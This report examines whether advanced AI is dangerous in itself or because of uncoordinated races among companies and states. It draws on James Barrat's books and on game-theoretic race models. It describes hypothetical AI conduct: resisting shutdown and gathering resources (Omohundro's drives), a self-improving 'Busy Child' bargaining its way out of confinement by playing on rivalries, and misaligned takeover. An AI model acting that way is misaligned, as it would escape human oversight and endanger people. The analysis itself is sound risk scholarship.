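# Is AI dangerous in itself, or because many companies and governments develop it without coordination?

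## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Many researchers, company heads and writers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale, even human extinction. They disagree about the source of the danger. Some think it is the technology itself, because people might be unable to control a machine far more capable than themselves, and then it would hardly matter who had built it. Others think the danger comes from many companies and governments building the same thing at once, each afraid of coming second, with no authority above them all. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a short account of his book *The Intelligence Explosion*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat says companies and governments are racing because whoever gets there first could dominate whole industries and set the rules for everyone else.

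The answer matters for policy. If the danger comes mostly from a lack of coordination, an agreement among developers could remove most of it while AI development continued. If the danger comes from the technology itself, an agreement would help only if it stopped development or delayed it long enough for someone to find a method of control, which nobody has yet.

### Terms

In everyday use, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can do. Researchers have tried to define it more precisely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring them with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. By that standard, the AI systems of 2025 were narrower overall than an educated person but far better at some tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*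 (2025) lists many other definitions, including one based on how efficiently a system learns skills nobody designed or trained it for. Because the definitions differ, two informed people can disagree about whether the same model is AGI.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most writers start from a definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains".

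An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress becomes too fast for people to control. The idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so a machine that could do nearly every intellectual task could do that one too. It could then build a somewhat better machine, which would be better at building machines, and so on. The loop might run fast or soon stall, but a fast one would leave people little time to notice and correct a mistake.

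Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals. This can happen because someone stated the goal badly. In Barrat's example, an AI told to eliminate cancer does so by eliminating people. More careful wording would help in that case. Barrat also raises the possibility that a complex system develops motives its creators never imagined, which careful wording would not obviously prevent.

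In this report, a race is development in which each party speeds up because it expects its rivals to do so. Companies developing AI at a steady pace are not in a race, however many there are. Coordination is an arrangement in which rival developers or states limit their own conduct on condition that the others do too. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) uses an analogy from motor racing in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* When officials wave the yellow flag, every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake, so no driver loses a place by being careful. In August 2026, Siegler thought the leading AI companies were behaving a little as if the flag were out, though they had no formal agreement to slow down.

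### Who is building it

A frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI models of its time. The United States has few. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. In China, dozens of companies produce competitive models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are well known abroad, but Gul counts them as minor players alongside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Newcomers can appear quickly. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month it was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

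The Chinese companies are some months behind. One way to measure the gap is to take an open-weight model (one whose maker publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it) and find when a closed model first matched its score. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) did this for 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives estimates of about four months for the usual gap between open and closed models.

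These figures date each closed model from its public release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer. If the lead is about three months, a leading company could pause for roughly that long to do extra safety work before its nearest follower caught up, assuming the follower did not pause too.

Governments buy AI, compete with one another over it and regulate it, often all at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. The stated American strategy is global dominance in AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan for an "AI-first" fighting force, and export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese developers. Regulation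 has been light. In March the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI, and in June the president signed an order inviting companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. By August, according to Siegler, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also proposed an industry-wide standards body to test them, and other AI leaders supported the idea. The European Union has a law on AI but only one notable home-grown developer, France's Mistral. In an article about national security, China's minister of state security has called for more work on preventing the risks of frontier technologies.

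Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most efforts worldwide to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. In 2025, twelve companies each published or updated their own plans for managing risk as their models grew more capable.

### Two tests

Two thought experiments help to pull the technology and the rivalry apart.

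The no-rivals test is to consider whether AI would still be dangerous if a single careful developer had no rivals and could take as long as it liked. People who answer yes think something about the technology would make even patient and competent people fail, while those who answer no think the danger comes from haste or from somebody in the field being reckless.

The test removes every rival, rather than placing one careful company among careless ones. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if a single party changed its behaviour. It uses the comparison of an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. A company that slows down while its competitors carry on may achieve very little, but that would not show that care is useless.

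The easy-control test is to suppose that every AI does just what its owner wants, leave the rivals in place, and ask whether rivalry would still be dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On one well-known reading, the railways helped to bring on the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody had to misuse them to create the pressure to mobilise.

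They describe a similar path for AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. This could happen without any AI malfunctioning. Ferguson similarly worries that China, seeing the United States ahead, might move against Taiwan and its chip factories before the gap grew wider.

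AI would still pose risks if it were easy to control. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control), and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. An AI that always obeyed its owner would avoid most malfunctions, but its owner could still use it to commit fraud.

A person can answer yes to both tests without contradiction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, seems to do so. He discussed *AI 2027*, his forecast in story form, with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. *AI 2027* describes a rivalry between the United States and China that speeds up development and can end with misaligned AI taking over.

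### Why there may be no single cause

When two things have to combine to produce a harm, it may be impossible to divide the blame between them. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why.

In a simple model, the risk of a disaster is hazard times carelessness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Hazard is how readily the technology escapes control, and carelessness is how little its developers do to prevent this. If the hazard is 0.5 and a developer with no rivals is fairly careful, with carelessness of 0.2, the risk is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If competition raises carelessness to 0.8, the risk rises to 40%.

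Removing the competition would cut that 40% risk by 30 percentage points, so competition seems to account for three quarters of it. Removing the hazard instead would cut the risk by all 40 points, so the technology seems to account for all of it. Both calculations are correct, but the two shares add up to more than the whole risk, and the question of which one is "the" cause has no answer here. It still makes sense to ask which of them people could change, and what they would have to give up to do it.

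If the hazard is zero, carelessness adds no danger, because 0 × 0.8 and 0 × 0.2 are both 0. People who think AI is benign see it roughly this way.

Under the formula, perfect care would reduce the risk to zero, an assumption that many people who fear the technology itself would reject. To account for their view, suppose that no amount of care can remove some share *u* of the hazard. The risk is then hazard × (*u* + (1 − *u*) × carelessness). This is the original formula when *u* is 0. When *u* is 1, carelessness has no effect and the risk equals the hazard, whoever builds the technology.

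| Invented case | Risk without rivals (carelessness 0.2) | Risk in a race (carelessness 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard 0.5, care can deal with all of it | 10% | 40% |
| Hazard 0.5, care can deal with half of it | 30% | 45% |
| Hazard 0.5, care can deal with none of it | 50% | 50% |
| Hazard 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, ending the race is well worth doing but still leaves a 30% risk. In the third row, it doesn't help unless the developers use the time to find a kind of care that works, or decide not to build the AI. The calculations also leave out wars and other harms that rivalry might cause even if the machines were perfectly obedient. These harms would need a separate term.

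A small real case has the same structure. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineering might have prevented the death, and so might less pressure to impress.

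The American slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" presents a similar choice between blaming the tool and blaming its user, and critics have long replied that a shooting takes both a gun and a person. The comparison fails in one important way, because a misaligned AI, unlike a gun, might act on a plan of its own and cause a result that nobody wanted.

### Four views and where they part

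Barrat represents the view that the danger comes from many developers working without common oversight, although he also worries about alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that superintelligence would be dangerous whoever made it. On their book's website, under the heading *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they describe today's chatbots as an intermediate stage on the companies' way to superintelligence. Others, including the investor Marc Andreessen, think AI is benign or at least controllable by ordinary means, though Ferguson quotes Andreessen conceding that AI "will make it easier for bad people to do bad things".

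The remaining view, contrary to Barrat's, is that having many developers is a protection. People who hold it fear concentration of power, where a few people or one state control the strongest AI and others cannot check them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, makes a similar argument from its own history. It says one company once tried to control access to the web, and an open community prevented it.

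Much of the disagreement is over whether a careful developer could build advanced AI safely. Yudkowsky and Soares think no developer now knows how to build a superintelligence safely, however hard it tries. Barrat's proposal of oversight and regulation makes most sense if a developer with enough time and supervision could succeed. People who agree on this may still disagree about whether competition makes developers less careful. It might, if those who stop to test fall behind, or it might make them more careful, if customers abandon unsafe products and rivals expose each other's faults. Someone who is sure that competition makes developers less careful may still doubt that rivals can coordinate, because each would have to trust that the others were not secretly continuing their work.

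## James Barrat's argument about many developers and no common oversight

James Barrat, who has made documentaries for National Geographic, PBS and the Discovery Channel, became interested in AI through one of his films. In 2000 he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for a television programme about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film in which a ship's computer turns on its crew. Kurzweil and Brooks were optimistic about machines smarter than people. Clarke told Barrat that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, and that anything more intelligent would steer it instead.

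Barrat began writing about AI in 2009 and published *Our Final Invention* in 2013. In WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming*, an interview broadcast on 12 May 2026, he recalled that he had meant the book partly as a celebration. But experts kept mentioning, in the last five minutes of the lectures he attended, that the technology might escape control and even destroy us. He published a second book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in September 2025.

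Barrat credits most of the theory to others, especially Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AI would develop "drives" such as self-protection whatever job its makers gave it. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, an interview from early 2014, Barrat said his own contribution was the claim that people would also misuse AI on the way to human-level intelligence, through crime and mistakes.

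### The argument in five steps

Most of the argument is in that 2014 interview, and his books and other interviews supply the rest.

1. AI is a dual-use technology, capable of great good and great harm. Barrat, in *Our Final Invention*, compares it to nuclear fission, which can light cities or incinerate them, and thinks the AI of 2013 was where fission had been in the 1930s.
2. Profit and military advantage push many organisations to build it at once. A virtual human brain at the price of a computer would be "the most lucrative commodity in history", Barrat told Smithsonian magazine. He listed Google, IBM, some smaller companies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as competitors. He also counted 56 nations developing battlefield robots.
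3. Secrecy stops these organisations from sharing what they know about safety. Google and IBM will not show their work to competitors, and the Pentagon will not open its laboratories to China. Some start-ups hide what they are doing altogether, he said in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat*, an interview from 2017.
4. Safeguards fall behind. With trillions of dollars at stake, he expected developers to work with "haste, not stewardship".
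5. In as little as a decade, half a dozen companies and nations have computers that match or surpass human intelligence. The computers become expert at programming better computers and soon leave people far behind. Meanwhile, armies turn each generation of them into weapons.

The last step was roughly right about who would be competing but wrong about the date. A handful of American companies now lead, with Chinese companies some months behind, but Barrat said in May 2026 that nobody had yet built AGI.

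His history of fission is also slightly wrong. He has said that people in the 1920s and 1930s hoped to get free energy from it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission only in December 1938, and the first atomic bombs fell less than seven years later. If anything, the correction strengthens his point that the world had very little time to prepare.

The third step, on secrecy, is hard to turn into advice. Barrat wants developers to be open about safety, but he is wary of openness about the systems themselves. The Kirkus review of his second book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, says the book includes a comparison between releasing open-source code and publishing the plans for a nuclear bomb. Developers would therefore have to share their safety methods but keep their models private, which is difficult if the two kinds of knowledge overlap. In a clip that WXXI played during the May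 interview, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that work which sounds like alignment research also helps to make models more capable, and that the division is "much fuzzier than people think". A company that shared a good safety technique with its rivals might also help them build a better product.

The fourth step in Barrat's argument is that safeguards lag, and competition is only one of the reasons he gives. When Smithsonian magazine asked him why people had not done more to prevent a disaster, he said that some experts thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about, while others had DARPA contracts and did not want to raise issues they considered political. He also blamed normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that what has never happened never will. Miller (2013), in *Artificial intelligence*, a *Washington Post* column based on another interview with Barrat, adds that many researchers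 assumed they could build machines that shared human values. When Barrat pressed them, most admitted that this was wishful thinking. A developer with no rivals could also neglect safety for these reasons, for example if its staff thought the danger was remote.

Competition matters more in Barrat's account of what the winner gets. He says that the first AI able to improve itself "is already the winner", which seems to conflict with his view that half a dozen developers will arrive together. The story that opens *Our Final Invention* helps explain why he can say both. In it, scientists have built an AI they call the Busy Child, which rewrites its own program every few minutes and becomes 3% more intelligent each time. After two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. At that rate, going from human level to a thousand times human level takes about 234 rewrites, or one every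 12 minutes. A rival whose machine reached human level one day later would then face a machine about 32 times as intelligent as its own.

The numbers are fictional, and they depend on each improvement being as easy as the last. But anyone who believed similar numbers would see even a one-day lead as decisive and would be very reluctant to spend a month on extra tests.

### Whether he blames the race or the technology

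A reviewer for the website Singularity Hub summed up Barrat's position as "The problem isn't AI, Barrat argues, it's us". Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, similarly concluded in his 2013 Scientific American review of *Our Final Invention* that the risk ultimately comes from the people who design AI, those who pay them and other influential people.

Allison Berke reads Barrat differently in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay for a US Air Force journal. She says he regards the negative consequences of AI as "intrinsic to its development" and, having taken the harm for granted, concentrates on who will want to build AI and what goals their motives suggest they will give it. This would explain why the Singularity Hub reviewer came away with the opposite impression, because Barrat gives a great deal of space to companies, armies and spies even though, on Berke's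 reading, he thinks the harm would come anyway.

In *What Do Bhopal And Chernobyl Have To Do With Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay from about January 2015, Barrat discusses the claim that the problem is the people who control AI and not AI itself. He compares it to the American gun lobby's defence of selling military-grade weapons to civilians, but says that in the case of AI "it's half-true". To support the true half, he cites defence contractors building drones that choose their own targets, the NSA's surveillance, and Google, whose Street View cars had collected data from private Wi-Fi networks. He then uses Omohundro's theory to argue that AI itself is also a problem. The theory predicts that a machine able to improve itself would try to prevent its own shutdown and gather resources, but not that it would be friendly to humans. Avoiding shutdown and gaining resources would help the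 machine reach whatever goal it had.

So the common summary covers half of Barrat's view. A few months later, in an April 2015 essay for HuffPost, he presented one half as a short-term problem and the other as a long-term one. He borrowed the distinction from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had written that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. Barrat called the long-term problem "the crux". Omohundro (2015), in *Huffington Post article supporting our work!*, reprinted the passage about his own research and thanked Barrat for it, so Barrat had probably reported the theory fairly.

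The dual-use comparison works only for the short term. Barrat writes in the same essay that dual-use technologies are only as harmful as their users' intentions. That can't be true of AI if it develops drives of its own. The disasters in the title of his earlier essay are better comparisons, because nobody intended the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people living near a pesticide plant, or the reactor explosion at Chernobyl.

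Barrat's story of the Busy Child also counts against the idea that he blames only the race. The danger begins inside one laboratory, when the AI starts to improve quickly and its makers disconnect it from every network. Rivalry comes in later, as something the AI can use to persuade its guards. Barrat asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. One way out would be to offer the mice protection from the cats, who are no doubt building their own superintelligence. He then supposes that the rival nations have already signed a treaty against artificial superintelligence (ASI), and says that the humans would still be in a weak bargaining position. "Our greatest enemy right now isn't nation Y anyway, it's ASI," he writes.

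This comes close to implying that AI would be dangerous even in the no-rivals test, where a single careful developer has unlimited time. But the makers of the Busy Child were not very careful. They had never tried to make it friendly because it had always seemed harmless, so a reader could conclude that a more thoughtful team would have avoided the danger.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book, Barrat discusses artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples and whose inner workings nobody can follow. He says that no one can predict their output and that they can therefore "never be truly and verifiably" safe. He expected them to play a big part in AGI, and today's leading models are all neural networks. If he is right, a patient developer using this technology could make it safer but could never confirm that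 it was safe. He is less absolute in the HuffPost essay, where he says that the drives of superintelligent machines will collide with ours "unless we design them very carefully", which implies that careful design could work.

Barrat would also answer yes to the easy-control test, in which every AI obeys its owner but the rivals remain. The drones and surveillance programs he objects to worked as their owners wanted. He warns in his summary of the second book that whoever controlled a superintelligence could have unprecedented power over everyone else, and that AI-controlled weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene.

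Barrat's two explanations fit together if the technology is dangerous and the race makes developers careless about the danger. Baum adds a reason why the combination would be worse than either part. Drawing on the book, he says that dangerous AI is easier to build than safe AI, and so is likely to come first. A developer with no rivals could wait until it could build safe AI, but in a race, developers who wait will tend to lose to those who don't.

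Barrat also thinks that winning would be worth much less than the competitors suppose. A passage in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes* takes up a comparison by the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge between the AI race and the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. The superpowers had some idea of each other's arsenals, but Barrat says nobody in the AI race will know who is ahead, so everyone will assume that somebody else is. He says the winner will simply be the first to have to deal with the Busy Child. This part of the argument depends on the technology being dangerous in itself, because if superintelligence were easy to control, the competitors would be right to want to come first.

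I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, named both causes in biographical notes he wrote for an award in 1998. He never read the notes aloud, but his former assistant gave them to Barrat when he was researching his book. In 1965 Good had written that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the notes he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", and he thought that "because of international competition" people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

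Barrat retells this with a small change in the HuffPost essay, where Good fears that global competition will push nations to develop superintelligence "without safeguards". The note that Barrat quotes in his book doesn't mention safeguards. Good treats the takeover there as unavoidable as long as nations compete, whereas Barrat's version allows that nations could compete and still be careful. Barrat needs something like this more hopeful view if oversight is going to help.

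### What he wants done

In 2014 Barrat made two main proposals, both modelled on responses to earlier technologies. One was a meeting of AI developers like the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists who had paused their work on recombinant DNA agreed on basic safety rules. The other was a body "something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in partnership with corporations", which would bring AI makers together to share ideas about security. He also mentioned a technical idea of Omohundro's, in which researchers use an AI they have proved safe to help build the next one, and repeat the process with each new AI. In 2017 he told Mountain Beltway that enough well-informed citizens could force businesses to take safety seriously and would vote for measures that promoted careful stewardship of AI.

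Baum criticised the brevity of these proposals at the time. He counted only about half a chapter of *Our Final Invention* on solutions, which he called the book's one weak area. He was a friendly critic, and disclosed that he knew Barrat personally, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The book discusses MIRI at length.

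In his review, Baum went a little further. He thought people could either learn to design safe AI or prevent one another from building dangerous AI. Prevention would require harnessing the economic and military pressures Barrat had described, which Baum believed was possible because nobody gains from the destruction of humanity. He suggested starting with a ban on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares faster than people can follow.

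The 2025 book does not seem to do much to answer him. The library record for *The intelligence explosion* (Barrat, 2025) lists thirteen chapters. Three are about the intelligence explosion, two are about how bad things could get, and one is about the alignment problem, but none has a title that suggests a remedy. Titles are weak evidence, especially jokey ones like "Hop in, losers, we're going losing!", but Barrat's own summary of the book is similar. It makes five points about the technology and its dangers, then calls for oversight, regulation and transparency in the last sentence.

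Publishers Weekly's review of *The Intelligence Explosion* quotes Barrat as writing that there is "some hope in these pages but not much" and that he doesn't think we are going to make it. The reviewer found few alternative perspectives in the book and thought it was more frightening than convincing. Berke had earlier made a related criticism of *Our Final Invention* and two other books about AI. She thought all three gave too little attention to earlier technologies whose worst predicted consequences never arrived. One of her examples was nuclear weapons, where she gave deliberate cooperation part of the credit for avoiding the worst. Barrat uses nuclear history mainly as a warning, although the agency he wants to copy came out of that cooperation.

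He was much more specific in the May 2026 interview. Asked what the first step should be, he said that if he were king he would unplug AI, because nobody understands how it works. He would take it away from children, off the internet and out of sensitive infrastructure, and pay for a research programme on safe AI on the scale of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He still wanted an AI equivalent of the atomic agency, and now added that "we should stop everything until we've got that".

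The body Barrat proposed in 2014 was mainly a place for developers to exchange ideas while they kept working. The new one would have inspectors and could refuse permission to switch on an AI system. Barrat says the atomic agency, his model for it, approves nuclear plants before they start up, but the agency inspects nuclear material and national regulators license the plants. The new body would therefore need authority that the atomic agency lacks.

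Barrat is also unclear about when the stop would end. At one point he wants it to last until people know what the systems are doing, and at another until the inspection body exists. Governments could set up that body in a few years if they wanted to, but understanding the systems might take far longer. Barrat says MIRI has worked on the problem of control for 20 years without getting anywhere. If the body existed before people understood the systems, its inspectors would have no reliable test to apply, and would have to either approve systems that nobody understood or refuse all of them.

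In the same interview Barrat admitted he had been wrong to expect the NSA or another part of government, rather than private companies, to lead in developing AGI. He had expected this because the agency had a secret budget, which he put at $50 billion, and many of today's AI companies did not yet exist. Even so, in 2014 he had already named Google and IBM among the competitors and called profit the main motive. Having companies in the lead changes what oversight would involve. If a spy agency had been leading, the government would have had to regulate its own secret project, whereas it could set rules for companies as it does for makers of cars and aircraft. Barrat thinks it hasn't done so because the companies have bought the regulators.

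A listener named David wrote in to object that if America stopped, China and Russia would continue, and that if every country signed a treaty, their intelligence services would continue in secret. He thought America would do better to have a powerful AI on its own side. Vinge had made much the same point in 1993, in a passage that Barrat quotes in his first book. Vinge wrote that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that banning it "merely assures that someone else will" get it first.

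Barrat did not say how anyone would catch a secret project. He hoped that China also wanted to survive, and said he expected both countries to become frightened enough to cooperate. Earlier in the programme he had borrowed a phrase from the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who has said that people may need a "chastening accident" before they change how they handle automation. Barrat wished for an AI accident that would scare people but be small enough to survive, though he doubted that one would stay that small.

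## How rivalry between developers can cause harm

James Barrat argued mostly from examples, while economists, political scientists and philosophers have tried to work out in general when competition would make a dangerous technology more dangerous, often with mathematical models. They describe three ways rivalry could do harm. More developers means more chances for one of them to cause a disaster. Each developer may also take less care for fear of losing. And competition could take control of the economy and government away from people, even if every AI obeyed its owner.

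### More attempts

Suppose five developers each build a superintelligence without cutting corners, and each still has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. With ten developers, it would be about 40%.

The calculation assumes the five developers' risks are independent. If all five use the same methods, they may share the same hidden flaw. Then either all of them fail or none does, and the risk stays at 5%. Today's leading models are all neural networks, so the true figure for five such developers would probably be between 5% and 23%. The calculation also assumes all five attempts take place. If the first successful superintelligence could protect the world against later ones, only the attempts before it would add to the risk.

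Having more developers also means that more people judge whether it is safe to go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI. Under this curse, the least cautious party decides for everyone. Suppose five developers could each build a system that is too dangerous to switch on, and each independently has a 90% chance of recognising the danger. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one switches the system on, believing it is safe.

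If the five developers agreed to vote and accept the majority's decision, the chance of switching it on would fall below 1%, provided their mistakes were independent. Coordination helps a great deal here even though no developer is greedy or reckless.

### Less care in each attempt

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which developers can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability, which is a number for how good it is at building AI, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

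A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, while those with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, a team would accept up to a 50% risk of disaster if the alternative was certain success for a rival.

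Suppose two teams have enmity 0.5, and one leads the other by 0.2, and both know it. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could set its safety just below 0.8 and win. The leader therefore wants to be as careful as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the leader wins at that level, the follower can expect a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety to just below 0.2, and its expected payoff would then be slightly less than 0.2. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could expect 0.25 from losing and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

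The leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2, the safety level is 0.2 at enmity 1 (an 80% risk of disaster), 0.4 at enmity 0.5 (a 60% risk), and 1 at enmity 0.2 or below (zero risk).

An agreement could make both teams better off, including the one that loses. At enmity 0.5, the race gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both promised complete safety and kept their word, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. But once the leader is being fully careful, the follower could do even better by breaking its promise.

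Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up the whole distance between the worst possible team and the best. If the maximum is 10, it can make up only a tenth of that distance, so skill matters much more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these risks of disaster at enmity 1:

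| What each team knows | Maximum 1, two teams | Maximum 1, five teams | Maximum 10, two teams | Maximum 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability strongly affects who wins and each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then be careful, and only weak ones take risks. A team that takes risks therefore wins only if all the teams are weak, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

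The same reasoning explains why information can be dangerous. When every team's capability is known, the leader takes risks whenever another team is close behind, even if both are very strong. Two teams are close in capability much more often than every team is weak. At lower levels of enmity the comparison can reverse, but teams that know nothing at all are always the safest.

The model assumes that enough care makes the technology completely safe, as does the simple formula of hazard times carelessness. A team with no rivals would choose a safety level of 1 and never cause a disaster. Because of this assumption, the model can't show that rivalry is the main danger of AI.

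### When knowing more helps

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the earlier model's trade-off between safety and speed but adds chance to the outcome. In the earlier model, the side with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. If the weaker side sometimes wins by chance, cutting corners on safety improves a side's odds less, and both sides usually take more care. Public knowledge of everyone's capability is then often safer than secrecy, because states that find they are far apart compete less intensely. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead almost settles the race.

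Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of dangerous secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test whether the model is right.

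They also connect the number of attempts to the care taken in each. In their main model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, both sides carry out risky tests, so the loser's precautions matter too. Each side is then less careful, because its own precautions protect it only partially and it is tempted to rely on the other's. At enmity 1, if neither side knows its capability and both sides' precautions matter equally, each may choose only half as much safety as before. An estimate such as "5% per developer" could therefore be right for a single developer but too low when there are several.

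A race can be more dangerous when one side is somewhat behind than when the sides are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a state that is far behind waits because it has little chance of winning. A state that is fairly close behind a bitter enemy takes the risk, but becomes more careful if it catches up.

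They also found that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the total risk. Suppose a weapon has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and both sides think this is too dangerous to use. If engineers cut the chance to 15% and one side then decides to use the weapon, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 15%. Once the sides are already using the technology and have no more dangerous version to turn to, further improvements do reduce the risk. Safety research therefore can't fully replace an agreement about when to use a system.

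### Why a shared disaster might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why developers might race to build a superintelligence even if a misaligned one would kill them too. A developer that expects its rival to build the same dangerous system anyway faces the catastrophe whether it races or waits. Its decision then depends only on the prize for coming first.

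This works only if the developer's own choice makes no difference to the overall risk. If joining the race makes rivals hurry, or makes the eventual winner less careful, the catastrophe no longer cancels out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes this effect in its model and still finds that, above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

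The critical number also determines whether extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few firms it can also reduce the risk, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on compute could therefore raise the risk in a market with few developers, though it might lower it in a crowded one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can sometimes benefit from a believable promise to go slowly, because its rivals respond by slowing down too.

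People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes this. They argue that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, each side might prefer to hold back as long as it was confident that the other would. An agreement would then mainly need to assure each side that the other was holding back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it needs penalties, because each side would want to cheat even if it trusted the other.

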